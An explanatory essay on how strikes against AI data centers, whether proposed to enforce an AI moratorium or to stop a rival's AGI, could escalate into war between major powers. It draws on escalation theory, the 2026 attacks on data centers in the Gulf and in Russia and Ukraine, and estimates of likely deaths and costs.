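# How a strike on an AI data center could lead to war between major powers

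## Who proposes striking AI data centers, and which ones?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialised chips and their power and cooling systems, where a company or government trains AI models or runs them for users. Since 2023 a handful of writers on AI risk and military strategy have argued that states should be ready to disable such sites by sabotage, by cyberattack or, if nothing else works, by bombing. Some of them expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, to kill everyone no matter who builds it. Others fear that a rival government will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, before their own does. None of these writers speaks for a government. No state has openly bombed a data center to stop AI research. Iran sent drones against Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and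 Bahrain in March 2026, but The Intercept (2026) described this as retaliation for the American and Israeli war against Iran.

### Why these sites are easy to hit

AI data centers are large, fixed in place, and dependent on electricity and cooling. Writers at the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, describe training clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). They expect that a single training run could draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. A site that uses that much power needs substations, high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors and visible to satellites. An attacker could halt the work by hitting the transformers or chillers, without striking the chip halls.

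The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack first among the dangers to AI infrastructure, and warns that damage to a data center can spread to the power and water systems it shares with other users. It calls for an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion more for computing capacity. The $2 billion could pay for fences, guards and better network security across many sites, but it would buy only about two Patriot air-defence batteries with their missiles, too few to protect those sites from another major power's missiles.

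### Striking to enforce a ban

The best-known proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. In March 2023, a group of researchers and technology executives published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky answered in TIME that six months was far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and he asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower that cap over the years, and track every GPU sold.

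To enforce the moratorium, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. They should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

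Yudkowsky proposed a conventional strike, not a nuclear one, on a site whose owner might answer with nuclear weapons, and he accepted that risk. In a note he added shortly afterwards, he defended writing so bluntly about force, arguing that politics rests on force whether or not writers admit it. He has since insisted that he means lawful action by states and rejects violence by individuals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, propose warning the offending state first, then sabotaging or bombing the site with conventional weapons if the state carries on, even if it threatens a nuclear response.

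The argument for a strike is that a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so a state that builds outside a ban endangers every other population as well as its own. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people but leave survivors, so a government should risk one to prevent extinction. Most of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain will find the rest of the argument hard to resist. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred has to ask how much a bombing would lower it and how much it would raise the chance of nuclear war, and the strike could easily turn out to be the worse choice. Even someone who accepts the premise still has to explain how a strike would prevent superintelligence, since bombs destroy buildings and chips but leave the researchers' knowledge intact.

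MIRI's staff have since worked on the institutions that would have to come before any airstrike. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They favour an "Off Switch and Halt", in which states first build the legal and technical means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, then use them to stop it everywhere. They rate the risk of war as low in that world and high in a "Threat of Sabotage" world, where there is no common halt and rivals hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Their agenda lists whether such sabotage would lead to further escalation as an open research question.

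In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the computing that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Members could take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence or about to start. They could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or use military force to disable or destroy the hardware. Force would be a last resort, and except in emergencies members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would have to limit harm to civilians where possible, and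 they could not use an operation as cover for taking territory or changing a government.

The drafters base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That is a stretch, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and building a data center is not one. States that signed the agreement would at least have consented to the clause, but a state that never signed would be bombed under a treaty between other countries.

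The threshold also affects which sites are at risk. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so the agreement would cover a locked room in a city office block as well as a gigawatt campus in a desert, but a bomb is a plausible tool only against the campus. Barnett and Scher's low rating for the risk of war also depends on who joins. If all the major powers sign, enforcement means pressure on small holdouts. If one of them stays out, the same clauses amount to a threat against a nuclear-armed state, which is close to the Threat of Sabotage world that they rate as dangerous.

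### Striking to stop a rival

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, named the version in which rival states attack each other's AI projects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They claim that any state that bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI will face preventive sabotage by its rivals, and that expecting this sabotage restrains such bids. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile and bomb strikes on data centers. They argue that AI powers are already in this situation because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

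Yudkowsky imagines a coalition enforcing one rule on everyone, including its own members, whereas under MAIM each government judges for itself when a rival has gone too far and acts alone. MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A state with a nuclear deterrent threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, based on an estimate of what a rival is about to build. Whether such a threat would deter anyone is disputed. Barnett and Scher, who treat MAIM as one version of their Threat of Sabotage, add that security at the leading projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the work.

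By late 2025, mainstream debate in Washington included the idea of striking AI data centers. Commentators for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described opinions ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to a policy of military preemption, and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible (CNAS, 2025).

The same think tank, CNAS, set off the loudest argument so far on 27 August 2026, when it published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study's executive summary does not call for bombing anything. Stokes makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, and the one closest to the subject is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building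 AGI. Others include preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies. He warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* includes another passage, in which Stokes calls "kinetic attacks", with missiles and bombs, the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Both articles drew on an earlier report in the South China Morning Post, so their matching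 quotations don't independently confirm the wording.

Read at face value, the quotations show an analyst laying out options and calling one of them the worst. The headlines presented this as advice. Both outlets also say Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but he writes that he makes no judgment on whether or when it will emerge. He only stipulates a world in which it is imminent or already exists. In the same summary, he argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and sometimes could not. That weakens the case for a strike, because a government has much less reason to risk war over a system that may give its owner only a modest advantage.

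The term "laggard state" could also describe China, though Wilkins and most of the coverage take it to mean the United States. An analyst in Beijing who believes that American companies are ahead could apply the same reasoning to a data center campus in Texas, and TechRadar's writer asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers.

The Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group, quickly responded with an editorial. It called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed to the think tank's links with officials, including its co-founder Kurt Campbell, who later ran Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It added that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and that the meaning of such a strike "needs no elaboration". The newspaper also quoted Stokes as saying that the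 task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as a confession that he had wanted policy influence all along. In the fuller version of the remark, Stokes was comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Earlier officials had learned how the bomb worked and reasoned from there to policy, and he wanted today's officials to do the same with AI.

The Chinese news site Guancha headlined its story *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "Reckless in the extreme: US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centers". William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, also said that hitting Chinese data centers over what they might one day do would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

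An editorial in a Party newspaper is decent evidence of how the Chinese press would present a strike to its readers, in this case as an attack on civilian infrastructure. A Chinese leader deciding how to respond would face a public that had heard the strike described that way. The editorial is not a statement of what Beijing would do, and reading a threat of nuclear retaliation into it would be a mistake.

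### Whose soil, and whose chips

The proposals differ most in which country would be struck, and that probably affects the risk of war more than the choice of weapon does.

Yudkowsky's phrase "rogue datacenter" suggests a site in a smaller state that has not joined a moratorium, where the major powers have agreed to the strike or at least don't want to stop it. The state may retaliate, and people will die, but no nuclear power has a reason to fight on its side. MIRI's draft agreement works best in this situation. The difficulty is getting Washington and Beijing to agree to anything like it in the first place.

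A site in a third country may instead belong to a major power's companies, or stand in a country that the major power protects. The Gulf has many such sites. According to the Asia Society, Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the United Arab Emirates between 2023 and 2029, Amazon's cloud business has pledged more than $5.3 billion for Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for the first foreign site of Stargate, its $500 billion data center project. A missile strike on such a campus would damage American property, could kill American staff, and would hit a country that relies on American protection, all without touching American soil. The attacker would have to guess beforehand whether Washington would treat the strike as an attack on the United States.

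The last possibility is a strike on a major power's own territory, such as the United States bombing a Chinese data center or China bombing an American one. Stokes's critics have this case in mind. MAIM also leads to such strikes if quieter sabotage fails, because the projects most able to produce a dominant AI are in the United States and China. Yudkowsky's readiness to risk a nuclear exchange matters most here, since a small state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear protector could not start one.

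Which strikes the major powers would accept can change during a crisis. A major power might accept a strike on a small state's data center in advance, then object once it learns that its own citizens worked there. A company might rent chips in a third country to a customer whose identity the attacker doesn't know. An attacker that has every major power's consent could find out within a day that one of them regards the site as its own.

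### What escalation means

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. An attacker can therefore believe it has stayed within limits while the state under attack believes a limit has been broken. Strategists distinguish a rise in violence, such as a move from drones to ballistic missiles, from the spread of fighting to new places or countries, though one raid on a data center can do both.

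The classic account of escalation is Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, rising from a crisis that is hardly more than words to an all-out nuclear "spasm". Between certain rungs he placed thresholds, where both sides could see that the conflict was about to change character and might stop. One is the first use of a nuclear weapon. A higher one, the central sanctuary threshold, is the point at which the superpowers begin to hit each other's homelands.

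The order of those two thresholds makes a data center strike hard to place on the ladder. Kahn could imagine the superpowers using nuclear weapons in a third country before either attacked the other's territory. A conventional bombing of a campus in China or Texas would reverse that order, hitting a homeland before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The attacker will be tempted to rank the strike fairly low because the weapon was conventional, and the victim to rank it very high because of where it landed. Kahn treated the ladder as a metaphor and allowed that states could skip rungs, so it is more useful for describing such disagreements than for predicting how they end.

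A red line is an act that a state has said, or has privately decided, it will answer with force. Strikes on data centers involve two of them. The attacker has one about how far a rival's AI may advance, and the state under attack has one about bombs on its territory or property. Progress in AI is harder to see than a bombing. CNAS's Stokes concedes that AGI might emerge in a way that is neither discrete nor observable, which is presumably why he also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards it. A government could cross its rival's AI red line without knowing that the line existed, or be bombed because its rival wrongly believed it had crossed one.

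Strategists also classify escalation by intent. It is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage or send a signal. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but doesn't expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. It is accidental when nobody in charge intended the act, as when a missile goes astray or a crew bombs the wrong building. A president who orders the bombing of a Chinese AI campus, knowing that Beijing will call it an act of war, escalates deliberately. If the president believes the campus is purely commercial, but it also carries communications for China's nuclear forces, the attack on those forces is inadvertent. If a missile aimed at the campus substation hits an apartment block, the deaths there are accidental, though the city's residents may never believe that.

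The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, who described the danger in a 1982 article and then in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He challenged the assumption, common among planners at the time, that a war between NATO and the Soviet Union would stay conventional until somebody chose otherwise. He argued that NATO's ordinary operations would also weaken Soviet nuclear forces. Aircraft would destroy radars and air defences that also protected nuclear missiles, and submarines hunting Soviet attack submarines would threaten or sink the ones that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet commanders, with poor information in battle, would see their nuclear deterrent shrink and could not be sure that NATO wasn't doing it on purpose. They might then feel pressure to use the weapons before they lost them.

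That war never happened, so Posen's argument is plausible and carefully reasoned but has not been directly tested. It applies to data centers only where the site, or the power and communications lines that feed it, also serves the struck state's armed forces. Strategists call this sharing entanglement. From the air, a server hall that trains a chatbot looks much like one that processes warnings of a missile attack, and the owner has good reason to keep its use secret.

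## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Data centers became regular military targets in 2026, in two wars that had nothing to do with stopping AI. In March, Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. In September, Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers, hitting them several days in a row, and Ukraine responded by striking Russian ones. Both wars were already under way, so these attacks can't show whether a strike on a data center would start a war, but they can show whether the state that was hit retaliates against data centers and how long the damage lasts.

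### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, so the drone's intended target is unclear. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports structural damage, power cuts and fires. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an analysis by the national security researcher Connor Martin. Amazon's notice to customers, as Martin summarises it, mentions no deaths or injuries.

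Iranian state media present the strikes as retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran, as in Press TV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, later accused AI and data companies of "aiding invasions or killing children". He was objecting to work the companies already do for Iran's enemies, not to what a future AI might do.

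In March Iran also published lists of American companies' sites in the region. Late that month the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that answers directly to Iran's supreme leader, named 18 companies as potential targets. They included American technology giants and G42, the Emirati company building the country's largest AI campus. Cyprus Mail's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. Apple and Nvidia do not mainly run data centers, so the IRGC had moved from hitting data centers to threatening a group of companies, whatever they owned.

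On 11 March a strike also hit a data center in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, a state bank that the United States had sanctioned in 2007 for helping to finance Iran's missile program. The strike came ten days after the drone attack on Amazon's buildings, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it was retaliation in kind. The bank's ties to the missile program made it a plausible target for the American and Israeli bombing anyway.

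In April a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in June, but bursts of missile and drone fire continued. In July the IRGC's Aerospace Force said it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). EnterpriseAM's October account of the damage includes the March and April strikes but not the July one, so the July strike is best treated as a claim.

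In September, six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to data and services held only at two of the sites. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE. In Bahrain, it had no way left to recover data that customers had not moved before the service went down, and it promised its next update for early 2027. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups. The customers who lost data permanently were those who had kept their only copy in one place.

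The American response is hard to isolate because Washington was already bombing Iran when the drones struck, and no particular American attack stands out as a reply to the strikes on Amazon. The American measure most directly concerned with Gulf data centers was a set of export rules that the Trump administration issued in July, which let G42, and American companies working in the UAE, obtain advanced AI chips without a licence. As a defensive measure, the Emirati government is considering splitting its planned five-gigawatt campus, which would have covered 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, into a network of sites across the country. G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain both say they will harden their buildings, though they have not said how.

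The United States and Iran were already at war at the time of the Amazon strikes in March 2026, so Washington did not have to decide whether a strike on American property in a third country counted as an attack on the United States. It would have to decide that if a state hit the same campus in peacetime, and the mild response to the Amazon strikes is poor evidence of what it would conclude.

### Iran's threats since October

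Since October, Iranian officials have used threats against data centers to pressure Washington. Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August, warned that a renewed American attack would put data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region at risk. Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) reported the warning to foreign readers. Rezaei did not name a specific site or cable, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ* ("America's digital infrastructure worth more than $2 trillion").

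Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had plans to attack undersea cables and would try to prevent repairs. One of them said there would be "no more red lines" if Iran came under attack. Yadollah Javani, a senior IRGC political officer, spoke of seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. Cutting them could have little effect worldwide, because the research firm TeleGeography estimates that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. Ghalibaf then announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who provided finance, equity, land or energy to companies that Iran considers complicit. In late November, Rezaei told CNN that strikes on American-built data centers could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

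Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that Rezaei gave no evidence for his claim, and that the United States should hold about half of the world's data center market by 2030. It also notes that the supreme leader makes military decisions, so Rezaei's words do not mean anyone has ordered an attack.

Alex Vatanka, who directs the Iran program at the Middle East Institute in Washington, sees the threats as an attempt to deter the United States through investors. He thinks Tehran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press Trump not to resume the war. That seems right, since the officials tied their threats to an American attack. The confirmed damage to data centers in the Gulf dates from March and April, but the threats now extend to cables, covert bases, and the investors and landowners behind the companies.

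It is unclear whether the threats have worked. EnterpriseAM found that construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects was continuing without broad stoppages, and Microsoft announced new spending in September. But insurance costs have risen sharply, and an industry consultant said boards had become more cautious about new commitments. The war was unresolved in late November. An American naval blockade was in place, and Rezaei had not answered a message from Vice President JD Vance.

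### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia had damaged Ukrainian data centers before the autumn, including an important one in Kyiv on 2 July. On 23 September it began hitting them systematically. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* reports that the first night's drones disrupted the internet for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. More attacks followed on each of the next three days. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports that the operator Cosmonova lost its data center after two strikes in two days. Two television channels, one of them run for the military, suspended broadcasts. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'* (2026) reports that by 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, and that Russia's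 Defence Ministry was calling the campaign "a forced digital detox".

The outages were widespread but often short. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that one Kyiv provider restored service to most of its customers within about two hours. The hosting company MiroHost lost the data center that housed its Ukrainian equipment, but 90 to 95% of its customers were using servers abroad and noticed nothing. Ukraine had years of practice at keeping copies of data outside the country.

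Russia's Defence Ministry gave military reasons for the strikes. It said that one Kyiv site, New-Telco, handled internet traffic for Ukraine's Defence Ministry, and that another, United DC, served Ukrainian security agencies. It said other sites processed intelligence and satellite images. The Russian technology site CNews repeated these claims as fact in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* ("Major data center of Ukraine's armed forces hit", 2026). The Kyiv Independent could not verify them. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites civilian infrastructure that carries warnings of incoming missiles.

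Both descriptions could be true of the same building, since an internet exchange can carry both missile alerts and an army's messages. Strategists worry about this kind of entanglement, which here became an argument for bombing instead of a reason for restraint. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, says a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Outsiders can rarely check either condition, because the evidence is on the servers. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, thinks that strikes like those on Yandex, the Russian internet company that Ukraine hit in October, probably break the law of war anyway. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* summarises both men's views from a Politico article.

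People died in Kyiv during these raids, but the reports rarely link the deaths to the data centers. An attack on the Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). It isn't clear whether any of them were at or near a data center.

### Ukraine's reply

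Ukraine retaliated on 8 October with a drone strike on a Yandex data center. Yandex is often called Russia's Google, and its cloud service runs thousands of other companies' websites and apps. The drone was a long-range Ukrainian FP-1, according to UNN's *A blow to Putin's digital empire*. Four more strikes on data centers followed within ten days. The dates below come from an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), and much of the technical detail comes from TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

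| Date | Target | What stood there | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo, Ryazan region | Cloud servers and two of the company's three supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown; nobody hurt |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | The company's largest computing site | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Cloud servers and the third supercomputer | Complete shutdown; no employees hurt |
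| 14 October | Sberbank (Russia's largest bank), Balakovo, Saratov region | Data center and AI hub, still under construction | The bank says its operations did not suffer |
| 18 October | VKontakte (Russia's main social network), St Petersburg | Servers for the network | The company has said little |

On the day of the first strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that Ukraine always responds "зеркально" ("like a mirror"), according to Oboz.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers, he said, so Ukraine hit one of Russia's. He was speaking after Russian attacks that had killed 29 people in Pryluky, five of them children, and more than 30 in Kramatorsk, and he promised a response to those as well. His government was under so much pressure that it would probably have hit something in Russia that week even if Russia had not attacked any data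 centers.

Taxi, food delivery, online payment and map services in Russia failed at once, and some courts postponed hearings. Over 80 services on Yandex's cloud platform reported problems after the Vladimir strike, including the one that lets developers build on the company's language model, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but it lost the use of two and part of a third in four days. Russian law made the disruption worse by requiring companies to store data inside the country, which left them with fewer copies abroad than Ukrainian companies had.

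The repairs will take longer than the outages did. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and cites an estimate of up to six months for full repair. Some experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought it could take years. By 10 November most services were back, and Yandex had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The company said it could not recover the rest because equipment was critically damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (Meduza, 2026). Amazon customers without a second copy also lost data permanently.

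### Did the strikes set back Russian AI?

The October strikes came closer than anything in the Gulf to an attack on AI development, because the Yandex sites held the machines that the company uses to train its models. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet freedom activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Singapore broadcaster CNA headlined its report on the Balakovo strike *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). Zelensky said the strike on Sasovo, where the supercomputers were, was a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

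It isn't certain that the strikes destroyed any of Yandex's supercomputers. Martin expected a setback because they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace under American export controls, and UNN reported that all three had stopped working. Yandex says that the supercomputers in two of the damaged centers survived and that it has moved them elsewhere, according to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. Sasovo and Vladimir were the only sites with supercomputers, so if the company is right, it lost none. Both reports could be true, because a supercomputer that stopped when its building lost power could still work somewhere else. But Yandex has an obvious interest in saying that the machines survived, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

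The drones shut down two buildings completely, but the chips that mattered most for AI may have been taken away by truck. A similar strike might therefore only interrupt an AI training program. To end one, an attacker would need to destroy the chips themselves and then watch for replacements.

The machines were also small by current standards. Their combined peak performance is about 70 petaflops, equivalent to a few thousand A100s, a chip from 2020. This is a small fraction of the computing power in the largest American training clusters. Martin estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China, and expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. The machines Russia lost in October were useful, but they could not have decided its position among the great powers, so its reaction is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond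 to losing a leading laboratory's main campus.

### Did the exchange stay on data centers?

Russia continued its strikes after the reply in kind. It hit a data center of UkrSibbank in Kyiv in early October. On 23 November Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have hit an oil refinery, electrical substations, a locomotive and the server rooms of a company called MKM Telecom, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. On the night of 2 December Russian drones struck a data center in Dnipro and logistics depots in Odesa and Pryluky. CNews had no information on the extent of the damage in Dnipro.

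Russia's Defence Ministry justified the Dnipro strike by saying that the site supplied Ukraine's armed forces with communications and fast internet for handling intelligence. It did not present the attack as revenge for the one on Yandex. The military commentator Yuri Knutov did link the two in the weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* (2026) in October, but he described Russia's reply as drone strikes on both data centers and energy infrastructure. Because the Russian campaign had begun two weeks before Sasovo, retaliatory strikes cannot be clearly distinguished from those Moscow would have carried out anyway.

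By late November, the Ukrainian strikes in the news were on refineries, a pipeline station and a power plant, as in the Polish outlet RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*. Ukraine had already been hitting refineries before October, but it paused these attacks for two weeks that month after what the media described as a demand from Trump, who blamed them for higher fuel prices.

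I think these events only partly support the view that data centers are fairly safe to attack. Russia and Ukraine traded strikes on them for weeks without either side treating the exchange as a new kind of war, and Ukraine carefully matched its first response to the Russian attack. But both sides were already holding back very little. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities and power stations for more than four years, and Ukraine had been burning Russian refineries and warehouses, so a new type of target added little to the war. Between two countries at peace, the same drone strike would be the first act of violence, and the government that was hit would have no established level of fighting to guide its response.

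The attacks also differed from the case that worries Stokes's critics, in which one major power bombs another. Iran hit a nuclear power's property in a third country. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit the territory of Russia, a nuclear power that had invaded it. Russia had reasons to absorb Ukrainian strikes that it would not have had if the drones had been American. One was that it was already using most of its conventional forces against Ukraine.

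Future strikes may be harder to confine to Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine has stored critical data on servers in allied European states, which is partly why the September strikes did less damage than Moscow might have hoped. Some Russian companies are now looking at hosting in Kazakhstan, and two industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that a few had already begun to move. A Russian commander who wanted to destroy every copy of Ukraine's data, not just those in Kyiv, would have to consider striking buildings in NATO countries.

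## How many people would a strike kill, and what would it cost?

A conventional strike on a large AI data center might kill nobody or several hundred people. The toll would depend mostly on whether builders were still working there, because a finished site needs few staff. The financial loss is easier to estimate. The chips, power equipment and cooling for a one-gigawatt campus cost about $38 billion, nearly three times the price of an American aircraft carrier.

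### How many people work there

Published staff numbers for campuses of similar size differ by a factor of twenty. The developer CleanArc expects to create 50 jobs at a 900-megawatt campus in Virginia, according to Virginia Business' *Data center developer to build $3B campus in Caroline* (2025). Pitcock (2026) claims in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that Oracle, the cloud company that operates OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, typically employs more than a thousand people at each AI site as it grows. His figure may be too high, since he is a senior vice president at Oracle, which needs towns to welcome its projects. CleanArc's figure may be too low, because its $3 billion budget would not buy chips for 900 megawatts, so the 50 jobs probably leave out the technicians its tenants would employ.

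Two rough checks put the staff of a finished gigawatt campus near a thousand. Data center companies told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, that a 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a new building at Abilene with 738,382 square feet. At the same ratio, it would have about 150 workers, and eight buildings of that size would have about 1,200. The campaign group Food & Water Watch cites state data that work out to 5,400 permanent staff for Virginia's 5,050 megawatts of data centers, or about one per megawatt. But both ratios come mostly from ordinary cloud buildings. AI racks draw far more power each, so a gigawatt of them takes up less floor space and probably needs fewer people. Brookings notes that large projects often promise only dozens to a few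 hundred permanent workers. One thousand is therefore a high estimate.

Only some of the workers are on site at any moment. Keeping one post filled day and night takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks. Data Center Dynamics found Oracle advertising at least 35 vacancies for technicians at Abilene and several more for night technicians, which suggests a smaller crew at night.

A building site holds far more people. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation of injuries at Abilene, reports Oracle's figure of some 8,000 people and 20 million working hours on the first campus. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), by an Oracle executive, puts the number at up to 9,000 workers. Both figures seem to count everyone who has worked there over time. One electrician told Chow that he worked 60-hour weeks. If everyone did so for two years, 20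 million hours would mean about 3,200 people in an average week. More than 2,700 construction workers have been on the job at Oracle's New Mexico site, where the crew works from 6:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. six days a week (Oracle, 2026). If those hours are typical, a missile on a Tuesday morning would land among thousands of people, and one in the early hours of a Sunday among perhaps a few dozen.

Companies keep expanding their largest campuses after the first buildings are in use. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was still building its Colossus 2 campus in Memphis, Tennessee, in June. The third building had half a roof, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), while the site could already draw 946 megawatts for computing. An attack on one of the most important AI campuses would probably hit a construction site too.

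### Neighbours, patients and customers

Abilene is a mid-sized city with "no big cities around", as a Texas Monthly contributor puts it in Construction Owners. Memphis has about 600,000 people, and a missile that missed a campus there could hit houses and kill more people than a direct hit on the server halls. The Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk each killed about 30 people.

Deaths further away would depend on what the computers were doing. A campus that only trains models serves nobody outside the company, so destroying it wouldn't interrupt services for hospital patients or bank customers. A cloud site runs other organisations' records, payments and communications. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's Gulf sites, banks and payment platforms lost services, according to the Modern War Institute. Some sites do both kinds of work, as Yandex's did at Sasovo and Vladimir. Three companies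 use Colossus 2, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An outsider can't tell how much of the campus trains models and how much handles customers' requests.

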